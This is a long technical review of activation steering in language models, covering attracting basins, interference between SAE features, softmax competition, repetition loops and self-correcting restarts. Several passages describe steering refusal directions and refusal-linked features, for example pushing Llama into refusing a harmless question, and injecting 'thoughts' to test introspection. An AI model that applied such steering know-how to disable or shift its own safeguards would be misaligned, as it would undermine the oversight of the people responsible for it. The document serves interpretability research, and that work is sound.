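Gemma-2-9B, the main model in this study, had clear flat regions, although Janiak and colleagues reported that Gemma was an exception. The two studies used different measures and starting points, and neither study explains the disagreement.

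### Basins in Llama

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) mapped what lies between and beyond the flat regions around real activations. They moved an activation around a circle, keeping its length constant, passed every point through several layers, and measured how far the output moved for each small step. Where the output moved little, the layers were squeezing nearby points together. They call such an area an attracting basin. Barriers separate the basins, and a small step within a barrier changes the output a lot.

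In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, a barrier usually separated pairs of activations from real text, while artificial activations with the same mean and covariance tended to share one basin. The artificial activations also came to behave more like real ones over several layers. At first they shrank where real activations grew, which requires the layers to add vectors that partly cancel them. Later, their growth approached the rate of real activations. This looks like error correction spread over many layers.

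Much of this mapping used a single token preceded only by the beginning-of-sequence marker, so the MLPs received little of what attention normally adds. Finlayson and colleagues report similar growth curves with the context restored.

They then looked along a refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct. The maps often showed two basins, one with activations from helpful answers and the other with those from refusals. When they moved only the first token of a reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused to answer. Most of the later tokens also landed in the refusal basin without being steered. Steering one token can therefore have a lasting effect, because the refusal it starts becomes part of the context for later tokens.

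### Choosing a dose for each token

Finlayson and colleagues tested the basins quantitatively by steering Llama 3.1 8B toward Chinese. At layer 16, they added the difference between the average activations for Chinese and English Wikipedia articles, then checked whether the model's most likely next token was Chinese. They compared four ways of choosing the strength, each on 10,000 tokens of English Wikipedia and 10,000 tokens of other web text. The adaptive method chose a strength for each token that put the steered activation at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. To find the best possible strength, they tried different values on each token and kept the one that best avoided non-Chinese output. The table gives the percentages of predictions that were Chinese and clearly not Chinese. The rest, such as punctuation, could be either.

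| Strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Web: Chinese | Web: not Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference between averages | 59.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 18.7 |
| One tuned strength for all tokens | 68.1 | 11.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| Adaptive | 69.1 | 10.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Best possible for each token | 79.1 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 3.9 |

The adaptive method beat the tuned strength on every measure. It closed only about a tenth of the gap in Chinese tokens between the tuned strength and the best possible strength on Wikipedia, but about two fifths on web text, which wasn't used for tuning. The basins are therefore informative about how strongly to steer, but much else also determines whether steering succeeds.

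The bottom row shows that, with the same vector and layer, choosing a coefficient for each token raised Chinese output by 8 to 11 percentage points over the best fixed coefficient. Some tokens, mainly those in the middle of a word, still didn't switch language at any strength.

### How basins could bend a steering curve

If steering carries an activation from one basin to another, its curve should have a threshold at the barrier and a plateau inside the new basin. If the activation can leave the new basin on the far side, the effect should then fall. The doses follow from the angles. Suppose the barrier is 35° from the original activation, the far edge of the new basin is at 65°, and the steering vector is perpendicular to the stream:

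| Angle | Relative dose | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.36 | original basin |
| 35° | 0.70 | barrier |
| 50° | 1.19 | new basin |
| 65° | 2.14 | far edge |
| 85° | 11.4 | beyond the new basin |

Adding a vector only turns the residual stream towards that vector's direction, so the rotation can approach 90° but never reach it. If the new basin extends all the way to that direction, the plateau continues however large the coefficient becomes. A reversal requires a basin that lies between the original activation and the steering vector, so that a large enough coefficient pushes the stream past it.

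Several studies have observed the threshold, in many models and with SAE directions in at least one. Averaging over prompts can hide the threshold, so the straight line in log-odds that Bigelow and colleagues found does not rule it out. A sudden switch in the model's top choice does not prove a barrier exists, since the top choice switches in one step even if the logits change smoothly.

Researchers have also observed the flat stretch on the other side of the barrier, though mostly under favourable conditions. Janiak and colleagues and Shinkle and Heimersheim ended every path at a real activation, which the model handles normally, but steering may produce an activation that it doesn't. Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial activations from SAE features in GPT-2 small and found that the regions around them were less flat than those around real activations, even when the artificial activations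 matched real ones in how often features occur and how much they overlap. A plateau reached by adding one SAE feature may therefore be narrower or more sloped than the plateaus in the interpolation curves.

The idea that steering effects reverse when the activation leaves the new basin is still a hypothesis. Finlayson and colleagues propose that steering fails when a vector undershoots or overshoots the basin, and the success of their adaptive method fits this. But their results don't separate the tokens where a fixed strength was too weak from those where it was too strong. Their maps make it plausible that an activation could leave the basin, because the basins of real activations are concentrated in one half of the sphere, and the barriers along random directions peak at around 90°.

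The text after an exit depends on where the activation lands. If it lands outside all the basins, the later layers would receive something unlike any normal activation, and the text would probably become incoherent if they failed to correct it. If it lands in a third basin, the model could keep writing fluently about something else, so the steering effect would reverse while the text stayed coherent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's disclaimer feature might be an example, since at high coefficients it replaced talk of being an AI with a contemplative voice, but nobody has mapped the basins along that direction.

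## Interference from other features

Feature directions overlap, so adding a vector to strengthen one feature also changes the input to components that respond to other features. At large steering coefficients, this interference can exceed the thresholds that block it in ordinary text.

### How steering one feature switches on others

Suppose a later component measures feature g by projecting the residual stream onto g's direction. If the steering vector v and g's direction are unit vectors with cosine similarity c, adding αv changes this projection by αc. The effect on that component is the same as if g had become more active by αc.

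Many SAE features stay at zero until their reading passes a threshold. The SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, learn these thresholds during training (*SAEScientist-Bench*, 2026). When c is positive, a feature with reading u and threshold θ switches on once α passes (θ − u)/c. When c is negative, steering lowers the reading and can switch off an active feature. The shift of αc is only approximate for SAE features, because an SAE computes its readings with encoder vectors, which can differ from the decoder directions.

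Here are five invented neighbours of a steered feature:

| Neighbour | Cosine with v | Reading before steering | Threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | switches on at α = 4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | switches on at α = 5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 3 | switches on at α = 10 |
| D | −0.2 | 5 | 1 | switches off at α = 20 |
| E | 0.1 | 0 | 4 | switches on at α = 40 |

A steering coefficient of 3 disturbs none of the other features, while 6 disturbs two, 12 disturbs three, 25 disturbs four, and 50 disturbs five. B has a lower threshold than C, so it switches on first even though it overlaps less with v.

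An SAE has thousands of features, and most are nearly perpendicular to v. Each needs a large dose to switch on, but there are so many that they eventually outnumber the close neighbours. Take 16,000 features with random directions in a space of 2,500 dimensions. Their cosines with v have a standard deviation of 1/√2500 = 0.02. If every reading starts at zero and every threshold is 6, a feature switches on when its cosine exceeds 6/α:

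| α | 75 | 100 | 150 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine needed | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Expected number switched on | 0.5 | 22 | 364 | 2,540 |

If features pointed in random directions, quadrupling the steering coefficient would raise the number of other features activated from less than one to about 2,500. For comparison, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token in Claude 3 Sonnet. Real features don't point in random directions, so the exact estimates mean little, but a sudden increase in weakly related active features could help explain why text often breaks down so abruptly.

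Normalization caps how strongly downstream features can activate in components that read the normalized stream. This also limits how many neighbouring features steering can switch on, because a neighbour whose threshold is above the cap never activates. An SAE that reads the stream before normalization has no such cap, so it can show a growing number of disturbed features even after the model's own components have almost stopped responding.

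Disturbing other features can strengthen or weaken the target behaviour. Neighbouring features that promote the same behaviour make the steering effect grow faster as the coefficient increases. The effect levels off or reverses only if the other features oppose the behaviour, or if they damage the text so much that the behaviour disappears too.

### Features with close neighbours can be easier to steer

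In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues tested whether overlap between features predicts how large a coefficient is needed to steer with a feature. They selected SAE features that were more active on unsafe prompts than on neutral text and that affected the model's output. They added each feature at coefficients from 0 to 20 while the model answered 100 unsafe prompts, and recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points. They measured overlap by neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbours.

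Features in crowded neighbourhoods usually needed smaller coefficients to reach the threshold. The rank correlation between neighbour density and the required coefficient was strongest at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, at −0.546 across the 73 features that reached the threshold. It was −0.288 at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and about −0.2 at both layers tested in Llama-3.1-8B. Neighbour density helped to rank the features but was almost useless for predicting the coefficient each one needed, partly because the experiment tried only eight coefficients above zero.

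This result would make sense if the neighbours also promote refusal. In a follow-up analysis, the neighbours of easy-to-steer features had an average alignment of 0.129 with a refusal direction, compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. But Khan and colleagues built this direction by averaging the decoder directions of the selected features. A feature close to many other selected features would score high on both crowding and alignment, so the two measurements are not independent.

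Neighbour density also depends partly on the SAE, so only comparisons within one SAE are informative. For Gemma-2-2B, increasing the SAE's size from 16,384 to 65,536 features raised the average neighbour density from 0.194 to 0.323, yet the average coefficient needed was 3.39 in both cases. The language model was the same, and the larger SAE described its activations with more directions.

In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, neighbour density had no relation to the coefficient needed among the 98 features that reached the threshold. The 15 features that never reached it tended to have more crowded neighbourhoods, the opposite of what we would expect if neighbours helped steering. Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the Qwen SAE was trained, but competition between neighbours could produce the same pattern.

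At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, 92% of the way through the model, the text collapsed over most of the range of coefficients, for reasons that remain unclear. Khan and colleagues attribute the collapse to activation norms about 2.5 times larger than at layer 22 (188 against 75), which they say made each coefficient apply about 2.5 times more force. This implies that they multiplied the coefficients by the norm, although their steering formula does not include that step. If they did, the added vector would have been the same size relative to the activations at both layers, and without that step it would have been relatively smaller at layer 24. The reported norms are also hard to reconcile with the average of 772 that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured at layer 20 of the same model.

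These results give the smallest effective coefficient, but they don't show whether refusals level off or decline at larger ones. Khan and colleagues left off-target effects to future work. Their keyword test would also be a poor measure of refusals at large coefficients, since at a coefficient of 20 it agreed with an independent judge on only half of the answers.

### How many other features move?

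In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered with 300 features in each of four models, adding each feature's decoder direction at the last token with a coefficient of 1. Duan then used a second SAE, one to four layers later, to count how many of a fixed set of frequently active features had changed by more than 0.05.

For small doses, a later feature j changes by approximately α(∇φⱼ · v), where φⱼ is the feature's activation as a function of the stream and ∇φⱼ is its gradient, which points in the direction that raises the activation fastest. The feature counts as disturbed when the absolute value of this product exceeds the cutoff. This is the αc rule with the later feature's sensitivity in place of a neighbour's direction, so it accounts for the effect of the layers in between.

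In GPT-2 small, features with more crowded decoder directions disturbed more later features, with a rank correlation of 0.466. In Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, the best single predictor was instead how strongly the decoder direction would change the logits through the direct path. Together with the refusal results, this suggests that close neighbours can reduce the steering strength a feature needs while increasing its side effects, but no experiment has measured both for the same features.

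Duan varied the steering coefficient only in GPT-2 small. Features that Duan's model had predicted to be cleaner caused fewer side effects, relative to their effect on the logits, at coefficients of 0.5 and 1, but this advantage shrank at 2. This could be because larger coefficients disturb features farther away, whose number depends less on how many features are close to the steered one. However, a fourfold range of coefficients is too narrow to establish a trend.

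Side effects also appear in the generated text. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, steered Gemma-2-2B with every feature of a 16,384-feature SAE. For each feature, they generated 896 short continuations, ran the text back through the model, and compared the average feature activations with those for unsteered text. Steering with a feature that activates on months, as in "1st of January", mainly increased features for numbers and the digits of years, and steering with one that activates on "say" increased a feature for "hello".

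These changes are in the text the model wrote, so they need not come from overlapping directions. A model that has learned to write a year after a month will write text with stronger year features when steered toward months, even if the two feature directions are perpendicular. Steering with the month feature changed a common feature with no clear meaning the most, raising it more than three times as much as any other.

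Chalnev and colleagues used these measurements to design vectors that raise one chosen feature while changing the others as little as possible. To evaluate steering, they multiplied scores for the intended topic and for coherence, each between 0 and 1. Averaged over nine topics, the best result was 0.36 for the designed vectors and 0.13 for plain decoder directions. Less interference may explain part of the improvement, but in at least one case the decoder direction was a poor choice to begin with. Steering with the feature for London never produced a mention of London, even at high coefficients.

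Even with a vector designed this way, scores for some topics still declined at high doses. The score for London kept rising to more than 0.9, but the score for weddings peaked at about 0.75 and then fell. The design relies on a linear prediction of side effects, fitted at moderate doses, so it would not account for any feature that activates only at a higher dose.

Features can also depend on each other when their decoder directions barely overlap. The three Qwen features that produced placeholder text when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed them together had pairwise cosine similarities of only −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24. When they suppressed only one, the model could still do ordinary tasks such as writing a recipe, and they conclude that the other two compensate.

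### Direct evidence that one feature inhibits another

Interference can reverse a steering effect only if some of the features that steering activates work against the target. Direct evidence of such inhibition is scarce. One example comes from a research note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread about a model that answered questions incorrectly when the context was harmful. Harm-detection features in the attention keys combined with refusal features in the queries to lower the attention scores on the correct answer. Steering negatively with a single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%.

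The attention score is the product of a query and a key, so increasing the refusal feature lowers the score in proportion to how active the harm features are. The same feature could therefore have a strong inhibiting effect on one prompt and none on another. But the experiment removed existing inhibition and did not test whether adding a feature with increasingly large coefficients introduces new inhibition.

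Inhibition is also hard to infer from the model's weights. The direct connection between two features is the product of the first feature's decoder direction and the second feature's encoder vector, and it can be large just because the model packs many features into too few dimensions. Another note in the Transformer Circuits Thread demonstrated one of these accidental connections, called interference weights, in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so a large negative weight does not prove that the model uses one feature to suppress another. An interference weight might still matter under steering. It does little harm in ordinary text if the first feature is normally weak whenever the second is active, but a large coefficient could make its effect much stronger.

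### Gate features in Gemma 3 27B

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* provides the best-documented case of a later feature with a non-monotonic response. The researchers told Gemma 3 27B that they could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half of the trials. They then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, they added a vector for a concept such as bread or trees at layer 37 of 62. They built each vector by subtracting the average activation for 100 unrelated words from the activation for a prompt about the concept.

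At a strength of 4, the model reported an injected thought in about 38% of trials, averaged over 500 concepts. It made no false reports when nothing had been injected. The rate for individual concepts ranged from 0% for silk to 100% for garlic.

To find out how the model chose between "yes" and "no", the researchers used transcoders to identify the later features that push most strongly towards "No", which they called gate features. The top-ranked gate, at layer 45, normally activates on text just before an emphatic "no". Its activation was highest without steering and fell when they steered in either direction. Its activation had a correlation of −0.851 with the magnitude of steering, and two other highly ranked gates had correlations of −0.617 and −0.872.

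The gates change with steering strength and also affect the model's answer. Resetting the top gates to their unsteered activations during steering reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. With the gates' steered activations copied into an unsteered run, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials.

The features that suppress the gates, called evidence carriers, are mostly in the layers just after the injection. Each becomes more active as steering increases in the direction it responds to, and each slightly lowers the gates' activation. Some respond to particular concepts, as a geology feature does to granite, while others respond to interjections or informal transitions. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and no small group is essential.

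For six example concepts at a steering strength of 4, resetting all the evidence carriers to their unsteered activations roughly doubled the top gate's activation, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Resetting features only weakly connected to the gate had little effect.

A small calculation shows how features that only rise can produce an inverted V. Let one carrier have activation ReLU(α − 1) and another ReLU(−α − 1), and let each subtract twice its activation from a gate that starts at 10:

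| α | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First carrier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Second carrier | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | 0 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

This arrangement also implies that opposite steering vectors could both trigger detection, which the researchers observed. They steered with the difference between two concept vectors, first in one direction and then in the other. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs made up of concepts the model usually detected, and in 3.2% of pairs made up of concepts it usually missed. If detection depended on a single linear direction, at most one of the two opposite vectors could trigger it.

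The doubling after the researchers reset the carriers points to suppression as a cause of the inverted V. Normalization may also contribute, because a large vector in either direction shrinks the prompt's share of the residual stream. However, the inverted V was much weaker in the base model, before training as an assistant, even though that model normalizes its stream in the same way.

### Could such a circuit reverse an ordinary steering effect?

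The gates show that a trained model can contain a circuit in which stronger steering reduces the activation of a later feature. They also illustrate the problem Ameisen and colleagues raised for attribution graphs, since carriers that are inactive on the unsteered prompt would be missing from the graph for that prompt.

However, the inverted V peaks at a dose of zero, so at positive doses the gate's activation only falls, rather than rising and then reversing. The gate suppresses detection, which is the behaviour the researchers measured, so detection increases as the gate's activation falls.

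For a steering effect to reverse at positive coefficients, the steering vector would have to raise a feature directly and also trigger a stronger opposing effect that begins at a larger coefficient. Suppose steering with coefficient α raises feature B by α, while a second feature with activation ReLU(α − 4) lowers B by three times that activation. B rises to 4 at α = 4, then falls by 2 for each additional unit of α and reaches zero at α = 6. If the target behaviour depends on B, the behaviour would also reverse, and the text could remain coherent.

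The parts of this circuit are plausible, since steering activates additional features and some features inhibit others. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues found 26 features that activate when steering pushes Llama-3.3-70B off topic and that help it return to the question. But the experimenters did not track inhibiting features at each coefficient in the sweeps described earlier where an effect reversed, so there is no direct evidence that a circuit like this caused any of those reversals. The gate experiments also used one main model and a very unusual question, and the researchers chose the gates because they promoted "No". It is unknown how common such responses are among later features in general.

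## Competition between output tokens, repetition and self-correction

A steering effect can reverse even if no feature in the network inhibits another, because tokens compete for probability in the final softmax.

### Straight lines in the logits, a peak in the probability

Suppose a model is completing "Today I feel" and only three next words are possible. Their logits are −4 for "ecstatic", 0 for "happy" and 2 for "fine". Steering towards joy raises the logit of "ecstatic" by 2 per unit of α, raises the logit of "happy" by 1, and leaves "fine" unchanged. The probabilities are then:

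| α | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ecstatic" | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| "happy" | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| "fine" | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| "ecstatic" or "happy" | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

As the coefficient increases, "happy" first gains probability from "fine", then loses more to "ecstatic" than it still gains. A researcher who tracked only "happy" would report a reversal, while one who tracked the combined probability of "happy" and "ecstatic" would report that it levels off near one.

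As α increases, a token's probability p changes at the rate p·(s − s̄), where s is the slope of the token's logit and s̄ is the average slope across all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. For "happy", s is 1, while s̄ is 0.12 at α = 0, exactly 1 at α = 3 and 1.88 at α = 6. Steering keeps moving probability to tokens with larger slopes, so s̄ only increases. Once s̄ exceeds a token's slope, that token's probability keeps falling, so it has only one peak.

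Only the differences between slopes affect the probabilities, so subtracting 1 from all three gives slopes of 1, 0 and −1 and exactly the same probabilities. Steering then doesn't change the logit of "happy", yet the probability of "happy" still rises from 12% to 58% and falls again. A word that the steering vector neither promotes nor suppresses can therefore become common at moderate coefficients, because steering lowers the logits of words that were more likely.

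If the model always picks the most likely token, its output changes abruptly rather than gradually as α increases. It writes "fine" below α = 2, "happy" between 2 and 4, and "ecstatic" above 4.

### Theorems for a simplified model

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this behaviour is general in a simplified model with no layers or normalization. For each context (the text so far), the model has one freely adjustable vector h, which it multiplies by a matrix W to get the logits. Steering replaces h with h + αv, where v is the average h for q contexts that belong to the target concept minus the average h for q contexts that don't.

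The analysis assumes that the vocabulary of the training data divides into separate concepts of equal size, and that each context contains tokens of only one concept. It also assumes that a token z follows contexts of its own concept with probability a_z and all other contexts with a smaller probability b_z, and that the model has learned these probabilities perfectly.

Perfect learning is a mild assumption in this setting. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained such a model, it reached a loss of 1.3318, compared with a lowest possible loss of about 1.3317. The assumption about the data is much less realistic, as they acknowledge, because real contexts mix concepts and an abstract idea such as deception has no vocabulary of its own.

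Since everything before the softmax is linear, the logit of each token z changes at a constant rate, M(z):

M(z) = average of log p(z | c) over the positive contexts − average of log p(z | c) over the negative contexts

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call M(z) the token's log-odds. It measures how much more typical the token is of the target concept than of the contrasting text, and it corresponds to the slopes in the example. The steered probability of z is its unsteered probability times exp(αM(z)), divided by the sum of these products over the vocabulary. Under the first assumption, M(z) is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for every other token.

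Theorem 3.3 describes how a single token's probability changes as the steering coefficient α increases. The probability always rises for tokens with the highest log-odds in the vocabulary and always falls for tokens with the lowest. For every other token, it rises to a single peak and then falls. Tokens outside the target concept peak at smaller values of α than tokens inside it. The peak can be at a negative α, in which case a sweep over positive coefficients shows only a decline. The peak's position also depends on the context, so no single coefficient is best for every prompt.

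Theorem 3.6 describes a whole concept. Written for the total probability P of the concept's tokens, it becomes

P(α) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r + ν(α))))

where r is the log of P/(1 − P) before steering. The function ν(α) starts at zero and grows at a rate equal to the average log-odds inside the concept minus the average outside it. For the target concept this difference is always positive, so P rises at every dose and follows an S-curve.

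The S-curve is not always symmetrical, as it would be if the log-odds rose in a straight line. In the example, the log-odds of a joyful word rise by about 1.0 per unit of α at the start and by about 1.9 at α = 6, because "ecstatic" gradually replaces "happy" among the joyful words. When a log-odds plot covers a group of tokens, a bend in it therefore does not prove that something inside the network caused the bend.

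Steering with a large α in either direction usually suppresses concepts outside the target. If such a concept contains no token with the highest or lowest log-odds, then by the theorem's formula the change in its average probability tends to minus the starting value, so its probability goes to zero. In the paper's prose, the concept instead returns to its unsteered probability, but this contradicts both the formula and the proof. Zero is also the expected limit because at large α all the probability moves to the tokens with the highest log-odds.

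The same concentration happens among the words for the target concept. At α = 6 the example model writes a joyful word almost every time, and seven times out of eight the word is "ecstatic". A concept score would be nearly perfect at this coefficient, even though the model writes mostly one word. In a real transformer the concentration can stop before one word dominates, because normalization makes the logits approach a finite limit.

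### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues looked for these patterns in the eleven models they had used to measure cross-entropy. For a fixed prompt, they tracked the probabilities of the eight tokens most likely at α = 200. When they steered a middle layer, most of these probabilities rose to a peak and then declined, while a few rose throughout. They found the same pattern when they steered only the last token of the prompt and when they built the vector from just ten pairs of examples.

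A single peak is weak evidence for competition in the softmax, because normalization and later layers can also produce one. The theorem's more specific prediction, that the tokens with the highest log-odds end up dominating, held when Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered the last layer. It generally failed at intermediate layers, where most researchers steer, presumably because the layers after the steered one change which logits rise fastest. So the experiments support the predicted shape, but they don't show that it comes from logits changing linearly with the coefficient.

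The test of the S-curve used 32 generated answers to each of 12 prompts at every coefficient, and a judge model marked whether each answer contained the concept. The curves matched the prediction more often than not. Steering early layers gave more erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and a difficult concept such as lying gave messier results than joy.

In some of the failures, at certain layers and for certain concepts, a hyphen or full stop was the most likely next token over a range of coefficients, and the answers degenerated. This can't happen in the simplified model, where the fastest-rising tokens always belong to the target concept, but a real steering vector may raise a hyphen fastest. If a hyphen replaces "ecstatic" in the example, and "happy" stands for all joyful words together, the concept's total probability rises from 12% to 58% and then falls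 back to 12%. Competition between tokens can therefore reverse the steering effect on a whole concept if the fastest-rising token is outside it.

The judge's errors also made a steering effect appear to reverse and then recover. In Gemma 3 1B, the measured presence of "evil" rose early, dipped, and rose again as the steering coefficient increased. The early rise came from answers with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly accepted as evil. Most of it disappeared when Taimeskhanov and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions to include examples of related words that should not count.

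### From one token to a whole answer

Most steering curves are based on generated answers, and a word has many chances to appear in each one. If a word has a 0.1% chance at each token, and the chances are independent, it appears in 23% of answers that are 256 tokens long. At 1% per token it appears in 92% of them, and at 5% in practically all. A count of answers that mention the concept can therefore level off while the concept's probability at each token is still low and rising.

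Each token the model generates becomes part of its next input, so the chances are not independent. A mention of a tower makes further mentions more likely even without steering. The most damaging form of this feedback is repetition.

### How repetition becomes permanent

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, studied repetition in eleven unsteered models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model a passage repeated up to 200 times and recorded the probability of every token that would continue the repetition. The log-odds of continuing rose steeply over the first few copies, then kept rising slowly in most models. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), which studies pruned models, reports the same rapid saturation for a repeated sentence.

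The chance that a looping model repeats a sentence once more is the product of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. For a ten-token sentence, that chance is 35% if each token has a probability of 0.9, 90% at 0.99, and 99% at 0.999. Small increases in already high token probabilities therefore make a loop last far longer.

Top-p sampling, which many systems use, can make a loop impossible to leave. It keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9, and discards the rest. If one token reaches the threshold alone, the model must choose it. Chen and Wang call a loop locked when this is true of every token in the repeated passage. At a threshold of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages stayed locked through the last ten copies measured, depending on the model.

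Sampling from the full distribution always leaves some chance of escaping a loop, but that chance may be too small to matter within one answer. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for structured text such as tables and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. Under the recommended sampler, 59 of 360 outputs looped until the limit. With truncation removed but the temperature still at 0.6, which sharpens the distribution, 53 looped. At a temperature of 1, 24 did.

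None of these experiments involved steering, but they suggest why steered text can collapse so suddenly. Take an invented word whose log-odds of coming next are −5, plus α, plus 1.5 for each copy of it immediately before:

| Copies immediately before | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at α = 0 | 0.7% | 3% | 12% | 38% | 73% |
| Probability at α = 1.5 | 3% | 12% | 38% | 73% | 92% |
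| Probability at α = 3 | 12% | 38% | 73% | 92% | 98% |

Steering at α = 1.5 has the same effect as one extra copy of the word in the text. The model writes the word three times in a row in about 0.6% of 256-token answers at α = 0, about 29% at α = 1.5, and nearly all at α = 3. At α = 3, three copies in a row raise the word's probability above 0.9, and top-p sampling then keeps the model repeating it. The word's logit rises linearly with α, but most of the increase in repetition occurs within a narrow range of α.

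### Repetition under strong steering

Repetition is common enough at high coefficients that some researchers use it to choose the coefficient. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a procedure that starts at 15, because higher values often caused repetition for most features, and lowers the coefficient by one until the repetition stops. The procedure then averages the resulting values over a set of validation examples to set the coefficient for that feature.

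The effect of strong steering depends on the feature. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that repeated tokens are a common failure when steering strongly with standard SAE features. Its own SAEs learn some features that stay active over long stretches of text and describe meaning more than individual words. Those features began to work at lower strengths and continued to affect the meaning of the text at high ones. The softmax may explain this difference. As the coefficient grows, a feature tied to one word raises that word's logit much faster than any other, while a feature for a broad subject raises the logits of many words at similar rates, so no single word dominates the probabilities as quickly. This explanation is an inference, because the comparison did not measure those rates.

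Steering can also cause repetition more directly. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) identifies SAE features causally linked to endless repetition and uses them to generate repetitive text as training material. The same features are active when the model repeats an instruction at the user's request. A steering vector that overlaps with such a feature could start loops at high coefficients even if the vector represents something unrelated to repetition, but no one has checked whether this explains the loops in ordinary sweeps.

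Repetition can have different causes. At extremely large coefficients, next-token probabilities hardly depend on the preceding text. If one token has a probability of 0.9 at every position, it appears in runs of ten on average, even without feedback from earlier copies. This could explain the "E E E E" in the Eiffel Tower experiment. It can't explain repeated sentences, because the model has to use the preceding words to put the next ones in order. At a coefficient of +500, the Qwen disclaimer feature tested by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen led the model to write "I ponder on the nature of self-examination and its implications" and then begin the sentence again. The model was still using its context, so feedback from the earlier copy probably contributed.

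The size of the disturbance alone does not determine how much the text repeats. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified three features together in Gemma-2-2B, 58.3% of answers to everyday tasks were very short or stuck on one word or character. With random vectors of the same length, only 1.7% were. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing three features produced such answers 20.8% of the time, while random vectors produced none. Amplifying the same three features also produced none, although the vocabulary was less than half as varied as normal.

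Repetition can make a steering curve level off or fall, depending on whether the repeated text contains the concept. The sampling method also affects how much a model repeats itself. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used top-p sampling at 0.95, which can keep a model stuck in a loop. Other experimenters discourage repetition by lowering the logits of tokens that have already appeared. Output could therefore collapse at different coefficients in two sweeps that use the same model and vector but different sampling settings.

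### Answers that start again

Generated text feeds back into the model, which can also work against steering. McKenzie and colleagues found that a steered model sometimes breaks off, writes something like "wait, that's not right", and returns to the question. They call this endogenous steering resistance. It takes place in the written answer, unlike self-repair.

Five models were asked to explain things such as how to fold a fitted sheet, while an unrelated SAE feature was added at every generated token. A judge model divided each answer into attempts, counting a new one only when the model explicitly started over. It scored each attempt on how well it answered the question and avoided the feature's topic. The steering strength for each feature was set by searching for the threshold at which first attempts scored an average of 30 out of 100.

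In Llama-3.3-70B, 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers contained a restart, and 3.8% contained one that improved the score. In one case, the question was about probability and the feature was about body positions. The first attempt discussed standing, sitting and lying down and scored 0. The second explained probability and scored 75, despite mentioning a law of optics. In the other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, less than 1% of answers contained a restart that improved the score. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart.

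The rate of successful restarts rises and then falls as steering strength increases. McKenzie and colleagues tested ten strengths around the threshold in Llama-3.3-70B and found that successful restarts were most common slightly below it. This is plausible because weak steering leaves little to correct, while strong steering makes the model too incoherent to correct itself. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because the sweep used the same strength for every feature, which lowered the peak rate to 1.0%, or roughly two of about 226 answers.

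### Features that contribute to restarts

McKenzie and colleagues found the 26 features mentioned earlier by comparing feature activity on answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting all 26 to zero during steering reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the share with a successful restart from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce restarts, so the effect is specific to this set.

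The 26 features detect off-topic text imperfectly. Only about half were more active when the answer didn't match the question, and three quarters of the restarts remained after all 26 were removed. On 20 new questions, removing them lowered the success rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of about three out of about 239 answers, which is weak evidence that the result carries over to other questions.

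### Reading the text is enough to trigger a restart

Off-topic text alone can prompt a restart, so a restart doesn't by itself show that the model detects the added vector in its activations. McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and had the model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Under continuous steering on the same questions, the model restarted in only 2% to 3% of answers, and about half of those restarts helped. The added vector therefore makes restarts rarer and less successful, though the steered rate is biased somewhat low because the selection left out questions where the model had corrected itself early.

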